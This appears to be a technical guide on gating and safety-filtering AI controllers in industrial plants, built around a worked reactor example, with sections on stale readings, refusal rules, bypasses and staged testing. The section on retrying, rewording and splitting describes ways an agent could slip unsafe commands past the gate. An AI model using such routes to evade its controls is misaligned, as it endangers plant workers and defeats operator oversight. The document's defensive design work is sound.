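Ferrando also distinguishes what the AI attempts from what happens to the plant. Suppose the rule is "never request more than 15 kg/min without approval", and the AI breaks it once. The gate blocks the request, but the rule stays broken permanently because the request was made. If the gate refused commands whenever the rule was broken, it would then refuse every later command, including a sensible reduction in the feed. The audit log should keep a record of the attempt, but the gate should check each new command against what has actually happened to the plant.

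### How well filters work on learned controllers

A policy trained to respect limits still needs a filter, because many training methods only keep violations low on average. Bloor and colleagues call this typically insufficient for engineering systems. If nine runs of the reactor stay at 90 °C and a tenth heads for 115 °C, the average is 92.5 °C, well within the limit, but the tenth run still trips the plant.

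Yin and colleagues recently compared a standard predictive filter with two learned ones, a plain neural network and a network with the structure of a quadratic program. They used a process-control benchmark that simulates four connected tanks whose levels must stay within limits. In place of an untrusted controller, they used a conventional one with added random noise and, in other tests, a crude signal that switched from on to off. The first numerical column shows the share of time steps outside the limits with no filter. The others show how much each filter changed the commands, as a sum of squared changes.

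| Controller | Steps outside limits, no filter | Predictive filter | Plain network | Structured network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.2 | 2.35% | about 0 | 5.38 | 0.03 |
| Noise 1.0 | 41.02% | 3.96 | 38.39 | 15.47 |
| Noise 5.0 | 49.14% | 9.26 | 54.85 | 25.27 |
| Strong on-off signal | 93.63% | 62.01 | 55.62 | 60.73 |

All three filters cut the violations to zero in every row. The predictive filter, which had a correct linear model of the tanks, changed the commands least in all the noise tests. The structured network did better than the predictive filter on a different task, balancing a pole on a cart, where the predictive filter used a simplified linear model of a nonlinear system. The predictive filter broke the limits in 68% of steps in one test and found no solution in the noisiest ones, while the structured network had no violations. On this evidence, a predictive filter suits a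 plant with a good model, and a learned filter is worth considering where the model is poor.

Zero violations in simulation is limited evidence of safety, because Yin and colleagues ran only 100 episodes in each setting. A filter that failed in 3% of episodes would have about a one in 20 chance of getting through 100 without a failure. They also derive a certificate that would prove a learned filter safe for every state in a region, but it requires a linear model of the plant, which learning the filter was supposed to make unnecessary. The certificate also assumes that the filter solves its optimisation problem fully, whereas the trained network can stop after as few as ten steps.

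A filter can also reduce production, which squared changes to commands don't measure. *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, examines the trade-off between safety and productivity for a simulated robot arm working near a person. Across 10,000 scenarios, each protective measure made the robot safer, and combining them worked better than any single measure. The combination also stopped the robot in some scenarios that the AI would have completed safely. The institute calls the lost productivity acceptable but gives no rates, so a plant manager can't tell how much was lost.

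Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a suitable filter can perform as well in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the limits. They treat the filter as part of the plant. The filter passes safe commands through unchanged, so every safe strategy remains available, and it replaces unsafe commands with safe ones, so issuing an unsafe command brings no advantage. The best policy for the filtered plant, run through the same filter, is therefore also the best safe policy for the real plant.

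The proof assumes a perfect filter, meaning one that changes a command only if the command would take the plant out of the largest possible safe region. It also assumes that training starts inside that region, that rewards are bounded, and that the plant's behaviour doesn't change over time. The barrier filter on the example reactor isn't perfect, since it cuts 20 kg/min to 19 at 90 °C when a perfect filter would allow 20. Fouling violates the assumption that the plant doesn't change, because the reactor slowly loses cooling after the policy has been trained. As it does, the largest safe set of commands shrinks.

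Experimental results come close to the theory, but under easier conditions. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated robot car on two driving tasks, five times each. With a filter that simulated the car's next moves before allowing a command, there were no safety violations during training, and the policies scored as well as unfiltered ones or better. A second filter, which used a neural network's estimate of which states were safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter. The first filter had an easier task than it would have in most chemical plants, because a stopped car is safe, whereas a reactor full of unreacted feed is still dangerous after its feed stops.

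How a policy is trained also affects how much the filter changes its performance. A policy trained without the filter may keep proposing commands that the filter has to correct, and *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can make the combined behaviour too cautious. In that study, a humanoid robot was trained with a filter, then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without it. On a reactor, it is better to train with the filter and keep it in place afterwards. A policy that has learned the limits will rarely trigger the filter, so keeping it has little effect on performance, and it still works in situations that the training didn't cover.

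## Keeping the evidence current until the equipment moves

The safety filter's limit of 19 kg/min at 90 °C is right only if the reactor is still at 90 °C when the feed changes. Between the temperature reading and the feed change, software has to compute the command, check it, perhaps wait for an operator's approval, and send it to the valve. If the plant changes in that time, a command that passed every check can be wrong when it takes effect. D'Agati and colleagues call this the execution gap. Their experiments show that closing it depends much more on where the last check runs than on how fast that check is.

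### From decision to effect

In the conveyor example, a language-model planner requests a restart on the assumption that the line is in run mode and the gripper is open. An operator then pauses the line to clear a jam. The outcome depends on when the operator pauses it.

| Moment | What happens | If the operator pauses the line just afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The planner chooses to restart the conveyor | Validation can catch it |
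| Validation | The gate checks the request for the first time | The last check can catch it |
| Last check | The gate checks again before sending the command | The gate can no longer catch it |
| Release | The gate sends the command to the control network | Only the controller can catch it |
| Effect | The controller starts the conveyor | The pause stops the conveyor as usual |

How often decisions go out of date before they are carried out depends on how long commands wait. In a machine shop's production log, D'Agati and colleagues found that under 1% of decisions went out of date within a minute, but 14% did if they were made just as a machine became idle. Within an hour, between 5% and 43% went out of date. Commands that wait for a person therefore need the most protection.

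### What a request must carry

If a request contains only the command to restart the conveyor, the gate has nothing to recheck. In D'Agati and colleagues' format, a request also includes the time of the decision and the plant conditions it relies on. It has two time limits: a freshness window that applies at validation and a deadline that applies at release. Stop commands are exempt from these requirements.

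Each condition is a plain comparison, such as "line state equals RUN", so software can work out exactly which values a command depends on. If a value is missing or has the wrong type, the comparison fails and the gate rejects the command.

The time limits must allow for differences between clocks. If the requester's clock and the gate's clock may differ by two seconds, a gate enforcing a 20-second deadline has to refuse anything that appears more than 18 seconds old. D'Agati and colleagues measure age from the decision, even though the decision relies on older readings. *Approved Too Late* measures it from the moment the system observed the plant, which is safer for a language model that may take several seconds to decide.

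### Checking a copy of the plant's state

In the main experiment, an emulated controller held the line's current state and ran its program every 10 milliseconds. It sent each change to the central database that the gate checked, so the database was always slightly behind the controller. D'Agati and colleagues submitted restart commands, paused the line up to 200 milliseconds later, and counted the restarts that took effect on a paused line. In a second test, they resumed the line shortly after each pause.

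| Last check | Restarts on a paused line | Restarts after a pause and resume |
|---|---|---|
| Database, just before sending | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Database, with an atomic commit | 569 of 1,100 | 281 of 1,000 |
| Interlock in the controller | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version check in the controller | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The failure rate of about half is a poor guide to a real plant, because it depends on when the researchers chose to pause the line. The length of the unprotected interval is more useful. With all the components on one server, at least half of the pauses made 6 to 16 milliseconds after submission escaped the check. The corresponding range was 20 to 40 milliseconds on a local network and 160 to 200 milliseconds over a wide-area link, where 200 was the longest delay they tried. Earlier pauses reached the database in time, and later ones arrived after the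 conveyor had started.

In an atomic commit, the database checks a request and records its authorisation in a single operation, so no other update can come between the two. Every recorded authorisation was therefore valid when recorded, and the log shows whether the line's state changed immediately afterwards, which would help an investigator. The commit added at most 0.19 milliseconds. But it let through as many bad restarts as the simpler check, because the line's state can still change while the command travels to the controller.

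Ordinary software agents have the same problem when a file changes after they check it but before they use it. *Mind the Gap* (2025), by Lilienthal and Hong, reduces this risk by combining the two steps into one tool call. D'Agati and colleagues object that such a check still relies on what the agent or its gateway can observe, which in a factory is a copy of state that another machine controls.

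### Checking inside the controller

The controller that starts the conveyor is also the first to detect whether someone has paused the line. It can check for a pause in the same program cycle that starts the motor, which leaves no time for the line's status to change between the check and the start.

The simplest way to keep the evidence current until the equipment moves is an interlock that requires the line to be in run mode. Another way is a version check, which uses a counter that goes up by one whenever the line's state changes. The gate records the counter's value along with the state it checked, and sends that value with the command. The controller runs the command only if its counter still has the same value.

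Both methods stopped every restart on a paused line and let every valid command through. D'Agati and colleagues point out that these results follow from the design, so the test is mainly a check that they built it correctly. They repeated the test on OpenPLC, a program that lets an ordinary computer act as a programmable logic controller. About one in six unprotected commands took effect on a paused line, compared with none of 180 with either method.

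Only the controller may change the state the counter covers, and a counter value must not repeat while an old command could still carry it. The counter in the OpenPLC test restarted at zero and repeated after about 327 seconds. That did no harm with deadlines of a few seconds, but a plant would need a longer counter that also keeps its value through a restart.

The guarantee covers only the state the controller owns. If a command also depends on a production recipe stored elsewhere, the check on the recipe still uses a copy. On the example reactor, the torque sensor and thermometers should therefore feed the controller that moves the feed valve, but engineers then can't count this check as protection against faults in that controller.

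### A line paused and then resumed

Suppose the operator pauses the line, clears the jam and resumes while the restart command is still waiting. The line is back in run mode, so an interlock lets the command start the conveyor. In the experiment this happened in 28.5% of cases, no better than with no check in the controller. The version check rejected all of these commands because the counter had changed.

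Whether the restart is wrong depends on the plant's rules. The European Union's Machinery Regulation generally allows a restart after a stoppage only when someone deliberately uses a control. Releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not trigger one. Machines in automatic mode may restart by themselves if that creates no hazard. Refusing a command issued before the stoppage is the better default, because it is hardly a deliberate decision to restart afterward.

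On the reactor, an interruption can leave a hazard behind. Suppose the reactor is steady at 88 °C with a feed of 13.6 kg/min, and the AI controller requests 20 kg/min for five minutes, with a predicted peak of 93.8 °C. While the request waits for approval, the agitator stops for three minutes and restarts, with the feed still running. The torque is normal again and the thermometer reads 80.3 °C, so a last check on those two values passes. But the vessel now holds about 41 kg of unreacted feed, which can add 8.2 °C, and the warm-up could take the reactor to 95.7 °C. The heat balance would reveal the problem if the last check repeated it. A counter that goes up whenever the torque leaves its normal range would reveal the interruption even if the last check did not repeat the heat balance.

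Some plants already use an older method called select before operate. According to Schneider Electric's *Control Models*, a device first selects the equipment, and no other device can operate it while it remains selected. This prevents conflicting commands, but it can't keep the agitator from stopping.

### How many good commands a version check refuses

A version check also refuses commands that are still safe. If relevant updates arrive at random at a rate of λ a second, and Δ seconds pass between the two looks at the version, the chance that no update arrives is e^(−λΔ). The share of valid commands refused is therefore

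1 − e^(−λΔ)

The result depends heavily on which updates count. The rates below are illustrative, for a check that takes 10 milliseconds.

| What changes the version | Rate | Valid commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| Any update in the plant | 100 a second | 63% |
| A new value for something the command depends on | 2 a second | 2% |
| A condition becoming true or false | 1 an hour | 0.0003% |

D'Agati and colleagues found similar results. When their gate counted any update as a change, it refused 12% of valid commands at 20 updates a second and 64% at 100. When it counted only updates to the values named in the request, unrelated updates caused no refusals. On a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, the refusal rate was 99% at 100 updates a second when every update counted. The formula underestimated refusals on such boards by up to 13 percentage points, apparently because the measured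 delay left out part of the interval.

Treating every new value of a relevant measurement as a version change can still be too strict. In a replayed recording from a hydraulic test rig, the pressure changed constantly but never crossed its limit. Under this rule, the gate refused 37% of the commands that required the pressure to stay below the limit. The gate refused none of them when the version changed only if that condition became true or false.

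The reactor's thermometer shows a new value about every two seconds. If every new value changed the version, a request that waited 30 seconds for approval would almost certainly fail. The version should change only when the temperature crosses the 89 °C limit for a warm-up.

The database does extra work because it must re-evaluate conditions whenever their values change. With 10,000 conditions, it managed only 5 to 11 updates a second and fell behind the plant, so a change could go unnoticed for longer. The reactor has only about a dozen conditions. On one core of a Raspberry Pi or a similar board, the gate validated 148 to 168 requests a second, far more than a reactor that gets one command a minute needs.

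These results come from software controllers. In the OpenPLC test, the "effect" was a number written to memory, not a motor starting, and a field trial on a physical controller is still needed. D'Agati and colleagues also assume that requesters may be faulty but not malicious, and their prototype doesn't authenticate them. They don't claim to ensure physical safety. If a request leaves out a condition needed for safety that the operator hasn't made mandatory, the command can pass every check and still cause harm.

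### A freshness window for the example reactor

A version check catches changes that the controller has registered. It doesn't help if the data link has stalled and the last temperature reading is getting old. The gate therefore also needs a freshness window, which comes from the rule

longest allowed age = allowed change ÷ fastest possible change

*Approved Too Late* gives this reasoning for any measured value with a known maximum rate of change. For the reactor, suppose the engineers allow the true temperature to move by 1 °C after the reading. The worst ordinary fault is a loss of cooling. At a feed of 14 kg/min the reactor then heats at 2.8 °C a minute, so 1 °C takes 21 seconds. During a warm-up, at 20 kg/min, it heats at 4 °C a minute, so the window shrinks to 15 seconds.

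The safety filter has to make room for this 1 °C on top of the thermometer's own error of 1 °C. A reading of 90 °C could now mean 92 °C, and the filter's formula gives

F ≤ 91 − 0.8 × 92 = 17.4 kg/min

The limit was 18.2 kg/min with the sensor error alone. The loss is small in steady running. If both errors are actually zero, the filter lets the reactor settle at up to 93.4 °C with a feed of 14.7 kg/min, about 2% below the 15 kg/min it could take at its operating limit.

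The same 21-second limit works for the agitator's torque reading. If the agitator stops just after the reading, about 5 kg of unreacted feed collects in that time, enough to raise the temperature by 1 °C later. Both figures assume that the vessel held no unreacted feed beforehand, since such feed could release its heat much faster.

The window has to cover the whole path from the instrument to the valve. If the valve takes five seconds to respond, the last check must reject readings more than 16 seconds old. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026) handles slow computation similarly, by reserving a margin equal to the fastest rate at which the safety condition can worsen multiplied by the delay before a new command takes effect.

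Some industrial protocols can already enforce part of this. WinCC OA's *Compatibility of IEC 104 (interoperability)* lists time-stamped commands and a maximum allowable delay among the options of IEC 60870-5-104, a standard for remote control. But the delay limit applies only to the command, so a newly sent command can still be based on an old reading.

A window based on typical speeds instead of the fastest can be far too long. Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, simulated drones that avoid each other using slightly old position estimates. The drones had 0.40 metres to spare, so at a closing speed of 0.8 metres a second they could tolerate estimates half a second old. But collisions began in the simulation once positions were updated less often than every 125 to 175 milliseconds, because drones about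 to collide approach each other several times faster than 0.8 metres a second. Predicting each drone's current position from its recent ones made that limit 1.4 to 2.3 times longer in the main tests. Prediction would help less on the reactor, because a model that assumes the cooling works would still predict a steady 90 °C after the cooling failed.

Reducing the delay between a reading and the equipment's response is usually better than allowing a larger safety margin for it. Beger, Chen and Hirche (2026), in *Where to Put Safety?*, prove that a safety filter at the plant tolerates larger disturbances than one on a remote computer that works from delayed readings. For the reactor's filter, their formula implies that a reading one minute old leaves only 36% of the tolerance. A remote controller can still plan further ahead, so they recommend combining it with a local filter that acts last.

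An operator's approval needs an expiry time too. In *Approved Too Late*, tests on five simulated computing and network systems found that 3.4% to 24.7% of approvals that were correct when given were out of date eight steps later. Setting each approval's lifetime from its safety margin and the recent rate of change cut this to between 0% and 1.8%. But the recent rate is not an upper bound, as the paper warns. If a reactor's temperature has lately moved by 0.1 °C a minute, approval of a warm-up request made at 85.6 °C appears good for 34 minutes, given a limit of 89 °C. But if the cooling fails at a feed of 13 kg/min, the reactor passes 89 °C in 78 seconds.

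The reactor's approvals should therefore expire after 78 seconds at most. That gives an operator time to look at the gauges, but the temperature reading is good for only about 21 seconds. So once the approval arrives, the gate has to take new readings and recheck the conditions before it releases the command.

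## Writing the rule for refusal

When the gate rechecks an approved command, a check can fail, a reading can be missing, or the gate's software can crash. The refusal rule has to cover each case. It also has to specify what happens to the feed after a refusal, because the reactor keeps running.

### The rule

A command that can raise risk goes out only if every required check has passed. In a form that software can run, the gate releases the command only if

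for every required check: result = pass, and age of evidence ≤ freshness window

A check can return pass, fail or unknown, and unknown counts as a failure. It returns unknown if a sensor sends no data, a value has the wrong type or the calculation runs out of time. If the gate that D'Agati and colleagues built can't reach the database that holds the plant's state, it refuses everything except stop commands.

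The condition "every required check has passed" is also true when a command has no required checks. If an engineer adds a new type of command and forgets to list its checks, a simple program will release it unchecked. The gate must therefore refuse any command that has no list, and the engineers must explicitly write "none" for stopping the feed, which requires no checks.

The gate should also refuse a request containing anything it can't interpret. Suppose the AI controller requests 20 kg/min, "reduced to 14 if the temperature passes 92 °C", and the gate has no code to handle the condition. Ignoring the condition would turn this into a request for 20 kg/min at any temperature.

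Whether a command can raise risk depends on the hazard analysis, not on whether it turns something up or down. Lowering the reactor's feed too far lets unreacted material build up, and stopping the cooling pump could start a runaway. In D'Agati and colleagues' design, the operator's policy assigns each type of action to a class such as "stop" or "start", and a request has no field for the AI to claim a different class. A mistake in the policy is still dangerous, because a restart classed as a stop would bypass the gate.

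### Why stops are exempt

No conditions apply to stopping the reactor's feed, since a failed sensor could otherwise block the stop. D'Agati and colleagues likewise release a stop command if its format is valid. They record any conditions attached to the command but don't evaluate them, and an old timestamp or a missing reading can't block it.

A stop also cancels earlier requests for the same equipment. The gate records the time of the stop, and the last check refuses any request the AI decided on before that time. To test this, D'Agati and colleagues submitted a restart, delayed its last check by 40 milliseconds, and sent a stop up to 60 milliseconds after the restart request. The restart went out after the stop in 238 of 330 trials without the cancellation and in none of 330 trials with it.

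The cancellation can't recall a command the gate has already released, and it affects only requests waiting in the same gate. If the reactor had separate gates for the AI controller and a production scheduler, a stop sent through one would leave the other's requests waiting. All feed commands should therefore go through the same gate. Emergency stops should bypass the gate and keep their own wiring to the safety system.

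The exemption lets a faulty AI controller stop the reactor repeatedly, and each restart has its own hazards. After two needless stops in a shift, the plant can switch control of the feed to the fallback controller until someone finds the cause. Adding conditions to the stop would be the wrong remedy.

### When refusing is dangerous

If the example reactor loses its cooling and the gate refuses every new command, the feed stays at 14 kg/min. The reactor temperature then rises from 90 °C past 95 °C in 1.8 minutes and reaches the trip at 110 °C in about 7 minutes.

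The refused command might even have helped. If the AI controller responded to the cooling failure by requesting a feed of 5 kg/min, the gate would correctly apply the rule that a feed below 12 kg/min needs approval, and refuse. The reactor would then reach 95 °C in less than half of the 5 minutes it would have taken at 5 kg/min.

Every refusal therefore needs a response that suits the state of the plant. The gate must also check the plant every few seconds, whether or not a command has arrived. Otherwise, with an AI controller that acts every 15 minutes, the plant could lose cooling and trip before the next command prompts a check.

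### The ladder of responses

For the example reactor, the responses could be:

| Response | Effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Feed stays at its last value, if that is between 12 and 14.5 kg/min | The plant passes its checks and only the request is at fault, for example because it lacks approval |
| Reduce | Gate sets the feed to 12 kg/min | Cooling is between 85% and 97% of normal, and all other plant checks pass |
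| Fallback controller | Fallback controller sets the feed | AI controller is silent, has had three refusals in a row or is in an unfamiliar state, or the reactor reaches the Simplex switching temperature |
| Controlled shutdown | Feed stops; agitator and cooling keep running | Agitator not confirmed as mixing, cooling below 85%, no valid temperature, or the step above is unavailable |
| Trip | Independent valve shuts off the feed | The trip's own thermometer reads 110 °C |

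The limits come from the heat balance. With 97% of normal cooling and the feed held at 14.5 kg/min, the temperature settles at 94.7 °C, just inside the operating limit. With 85% of normal cooling and a feed of 12 kg/min, it settles at 90.6 °C. Holding doesn't apply during a warm-up at 20 kg/min, because the gate's timer ends the warm-up.

The gate has to go straight to the response that fits the condition. If it tried each response for a minute after a complete loss of cooling, holding at 14 kg/min would take the reactor from 90 to 92.8 °C, and then reducing to 12 kg/min would take it to 95.2 °C, over the limit before the fallback controller had started. IEC (2003) similarly requires that, for safety functions that must work continuously and have no backup, detecting a fault and responding to it take less time than the hazard takes to develop.

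### Processes with no passive safe state

Many machines become safe when they lose power, but a walking robot falls over. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a two-legged robot that moved small cubes along a conveyor. Its safe state is standing still, which requires its balancing software to keep working. Stopping too abruptly can make the robot fall, and a robot in mid-step has to put its foot down before it stops.

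Ding and colleagues cut communication with the robot in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. These twelve successes are encouraging, but they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. For comparison, the researchers use a conventional design in which two switches cut the power, with about 1.5×10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour. They have no such figure for the balancing software, so they don't claim that the complete system meets a safety integrity level.

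Some chemical processes have the same difficulty. IEC notes that a process may be safe only while it is continuously controlled, and that this control may be needed for a short time or indefinitely. If the example reactor holds 100 kg of unreacted feed at 90 °C, that material can heat the reactor by another 20 °C after the feed stops. The reactor is then safe only while the agitator and cooling keep working. If the cooling fails, the trip cannot help, because it only closes the feed valve, which is already shut. The core at Three Mile Island melted after the reactor had shut down, because the fuel kept producing heat without enough cooling.

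For equipment that doesn't go to its safe state when it loses power, IEC requires a secure power supply, such as a battery, and a way to detect power loss and broken wiring. The reactor's cooling pump and agitator would need this protection. The fallback controller should get the same scrutiny wherever the safe state depends on it. IEC says that safety functions that control a process continuously are rare in the process industries and that engineers should treat each one as a special case.

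### Failing closed and failing open

A gate fails closed if it refuses a command whenever it can't complete a check, and fails open if it allows the command. For valves, the terms instead describe the position a valve takes when it loses power. The reactor's feed valve should fail closed, but its cooling-water valve should fail open.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested gates on language-model agents that handled airline bookings, where the software would carry out any well-formed request even if company policy forbade it. Four gates raised the share of tasks that a small model completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%. The researchers chose to make the gates fail open. If a gate crashed, the system logged the error and let the request through, so that bugs in the gates wouldn't block valid requests.

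That is reasonable for a simulated booking system, where letting a request through restores the behaviour that existed before the gate. On a reactor, letting a request through can cause permanent damage. Gate crashes are also likely to coincide with trouble in the plant, because programmers tend to forget to handle missing or absurd readings. If the torque sensor's cable broke and the empty value crashed the agitator check, a gate that failed open would permit feed even if the agitator had stopped.

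Even rare crashes matter. An AI controller that acts every 15 minutes sends about 35,000 commands a year. If the gate crashes on one in 1,000, failing open releases 35 unchecked commands. If 1% of those are dangerous, they add 0.35 demands a year on the trip, more than doubling the 0.3 the engineers allowed for. Failing closed would cause 35 refusals a year, or one every ten days.

A gate that has failed sends no refusals, and the flow loop keeps its last set-point. The plant therefore needs a watchdog, a timer that the gate must keep resetting. If the resets stop, separate hardware switches control of the feed to the fallback controller, or stops the feed if that controller isn't ready.

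Failing closed can also make a gate useless. When D'Agati and colleagues made the network delay longer than the freshness window, the gate refused valid requests because they arrived too late. They recommend setting the window from measured delays. On the reactor, the window also has an upper limit of about 21 seconds, set by how fast the temperature can change. If messages take longer than that, the engineers must speed up the connection or not let the AI issue the command.

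### The cost of false refusals

If each check wrongly fails with probability p and the checks are independent, the share of valid commands that n checks refuse is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five checks each wrongly reject 1% of valid commands, together they refuse 4.9% of them, or about five a day at one command every 15 minutes. Twelve such checks, the number of conditions in the warm-up's table, would refuse 11.4%, or about eleven a day. Version checks may cause further refusals.

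Operators judge a gate by how often its refusals are right. Suppose one command in 1,000 is unsafe and the gate catches every one. Every ten days, it correctly refuses about one command and wrongly refuses about 49. An operator who investigates each refusal will find nothing wrong 98% of the time, and will soon look for a way to bypass the gate. CISA warns that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

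To limit false refusals to one a week, each of the five checks can wrongly reject a safe command only about 0.03% of the time. Repeating a failed check helps if the cause is random noise. With one repeat, a 1% error rate falls to 0.01%, and the five checks together produce a false refusal about every three weeks. But a repeat also gives an unsafe command a second chance to pass. If noise lets 1% of unsafe commands through a check, one repeat raises that to almost 2%. Averaging several readings is better because it reduces both kinds of error.

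Stopping the feed should take more evidence than refusing a command. If the gate checks the agitator every five seconds and stops the feed at the first failure, a 1% error rate would cause 173 needless stops a day. Requiring four failures in a row cuts this to about one every 16 years if the errors are independent. If the cooling has failed, the temperature rises by less than 1 °C during the wait of up to 20 seconds. The gate still refuses any request to raise the feed after the first failure.

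An average error rate can hide one bad check. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the correct solution to the task. All 161 refusals by one check were right, but 40 of the 42 by another, which covered baggage allowances, were wrong. The researchers also found signs that checks chosen for one model could block too much with another. A plant should therefore audit each check separately and repeat the audit when the AI model changes.

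### Bypass, reset and handover

Operators sometimes have good reason to bypass a check, such as while a technician replaces a sensor. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018) recommends designing systems to avoid the need for bypasses where possible, for example with a spare sensor that keeps the check running during a repair. It warns that time pressure can produce a "seems OK to proceed" attitude in the people who authorise bypasses.

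For safety instrumented systems, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 allows operation with a bypassed device only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must know the maximum time allowed for the bypass. *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, by Elliott, reproduces these clauses and a suggestion to limit how many bypasses can be active at once. Elliott works for Schneider Electric, which sells bypass software, but the rules suit a gate whatever product a plant uses.

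The replacement measure has to be as fast as the check it replaces. If the reactor's torque sensor fails, an operator who looks at the agitator every ten minutes could miss a stoppage while 140 kg of unreacted feed collects, enough to heat the reactor by 28 °C. A temporary rule that stops the feed when the temperature falls 2 °C below its expected value would act in about 45 seconds, when about 10 kg had collected. Withdrawing the AI controller's permission is often the simplest measure, since the plant can run without that controller, but it wouldn't be enough here because the fallback controller also needs a working agitator.

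Bypassing the trip is much more serious. The trip may fail at most 6.7 times in 1,000 demands, and every hour in bypass counts as an hour of failure. Without replacement measures, 59 hours of bypass a year would use up the whole allowance, even if the trip were otherwise perfect.

The AI must not have access to the bypass control. Kenexis describes a common design in which a bypass needs both a software request and a physical key switch, but someone may leave the key turned on. A timer that ends the bypass automatically would limit the damage, and AIChE recommends one for safeguards that a plant suspends during start-up. AIChE also advises against bypasses during non-routine process changes, so the reactor should not warm up or restart while any check is bypassed.

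After a hold or a reduction, the gate can return to normal by itself once the checks pass. A shutdown or trip should last until a person resets it. IEC requires this of safety systems unless their specification says otherwise, and Ding and colleagues' robot also waits for a manual reset. The reset should only permit a restart. Starting the feed is a separate command, with its own checks for unreacted material.

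A handover to an operator has to allow time for that person to understand the situation. An operator who needs five minutes can't be the first response to a cooling failure that reaches the limit in 1.8 minutes, so the fallback controller or a shutdown has to act first. The operator's screen should then show the failed check, the present feed and temperature, and the time left before the limit. Elliott recommends showing the active bypasses again at each shift change so that the new operator doesn't unknowingly leave one on.

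Control should return to the AI only after a person agrees, and the AI has to start from the current feed rate. If the fallback controller has lowered the feed because of fouling, resuming with the AI's last command of 14 kg/min could take the reactor back over its operating limit.

### Retrying, rewording and splitting

An agent that keeps pursuing its goal after a refusal may find a version of the command that passes, even without intending to evade the gate.

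The simplest way to get an unsafe command past the gate is to retry it. If sensor noise gives the command a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts passes is 9.6%. D'Agati and colleagues' gate matches a resubmitted request by its identifier and returns the earlier result, but an agent could send the same command under a new identifier. The gate should therefore compare the equipment and the value. After a refusal caused by the plant's state, it should block any equal or riskier command for that equipment, from any requester, until the condition that failed has been met continuously for a full minute.

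Some agents get stuck in a loop. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, an agent ran into the same refusal repeatedly and failed all five trials. Handing over to the fallback controller after three refusals in a row ends such a loop. At the false-refusal rate of 4.9%, three false refusals in a row would happen by chance only about once in three months.

Rewording a request has no effect if the gate reads only an equipment name and a number, but the agent might still reach the same result by another route. For example, if a temperature loop sets the reactor's feed rate, a target of 100 °C produces a feed rate of 16 kg/min, which the agent may not request directly. The gate has to convert the temperature target into a feed rate before checking it.

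An operator or program can get around a limit on the size of each change by splitting a large change into small ones. If the only rule limited each command to raising the feed by 0.5 kg/min, twelve commands could take it from 14 to 20 kg/min. The reactor's cap of 14.5 kg/min prevents this. Where no such cap exists, the gate should add up all changes over a period such as an hour and simulate their combined effect. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, changes that were checked and approved individually combined to drain a vessel.

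The agent needs some explanation of a refusal so that it can choose a better action. Reddy and colleagues use gates that return a reason, and they acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from this feedback rather than from the block itself. A reason such as "agitator not confirmed" is useful, but giving the agent the exact margin by which a reading failed mostly helps it find the edge of the limit.

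### What the refusal record must contain

The record has to let an investigator reconstruct what the AI requested, why the gate refused, and what the equipment then did. D'Agati and colleagues store the reason, the release decision and the reported effect separately, and mark the effect "unknown" until the equipment reports back. For the reactor, a record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
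|---|---|
| Requester | AI controller, policy version 3.2 |
| Command | Raise feed from 14.0 to 14.4 kg/min |
| Times | Decided 14:02:08, refused 14:02:10 |
| Failed check | Agitator torque: unknown, last reading 22 seconds old, limit 21 |
| Other checks | All passed; values and ages attached |
| Earlier attempts | None in the past hour |
| Active bypasses | None |
| Response | Controlled shutdown, after four failed checks in a row |
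| Effect | Flow meter read zero at 14:02:30 |
| Reset | Shift supervisor, 14:40, after replacing a cable |
| Later review | Agitator had been turning; sensor fault |

The gate should write this record itself, because an agent's own account can be wrong. It should also record stops. In one of D'Agati and colleagues' release modes, stops don't appear in the log of authorised commands, so that log alone would not show why the equipment stopped.

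The last row supplies the data for auditing each check. An engineer fills it in after comparing the refusal with independent evidence, such as the agitator motor's power use. If most of the torque check's refusals come from a faulty cable, the plant should repair the cable and keep the limit as it is.

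## Testing the controller before and after it takes over

The example reactor now has an authority table, a gate, a safety filter and a rule for refusal, but nobody has tested them together with the AI controller. The safest way to test them is in stages, each giving the controller a little more influence over real equipment.

### From simulation to full control

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends starting with stored data and simulations, then letting the new policy run beside the existing controller without acting, and only then giving it limited and finally full control. A chemical plant should also test deliberate faults and the real control hardware. For the reactor, the stages could be:

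| Stage | What happens | Passes if | Goes back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The AI controls a simulated reactor while cooling, sensor noise and starting temperature vary | 3,000 eight-hour runs stay below 95 °C | Any run crosses 95 °C: retrain |
| Fault injection | Engineers add faults such as a stuck thermometer, lost cooling or a crashed gate | The right response comes in time in 300 trials of each fault | The AI makes a fault worse: simulation |
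| Hardware in the loop | The real gate, network and controllers run a simulated reactor | For a week, no command relies on readings over 21 seconds old, and every handover to the fallback works | The equipment behaves unlike its simulation: fault injection |
| Alongside operators | The AI reads live data and proposes feeds but can't set them | Engineers find no dangerous command in 3,000 proposals | Any proposal is dangerous: simulation |
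| Limited control | The AI sets the feed between 13.5 and 14.2 kg/min while an operator watches | 30 days pass with no operator takeover and no temperature above 92.9 °C | Either happens: alongside operators |
| Full control | The AI uses its whole authority table | No end point; monitoring continues | Refusals or near misses rise: limited control |

After 3,000 tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the controller would fail in fewer than one case in 1,000. After 300, they can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than one in 100. Both limits apply only to cases like those tested, and a plant with worse hazards would need stricter ones.

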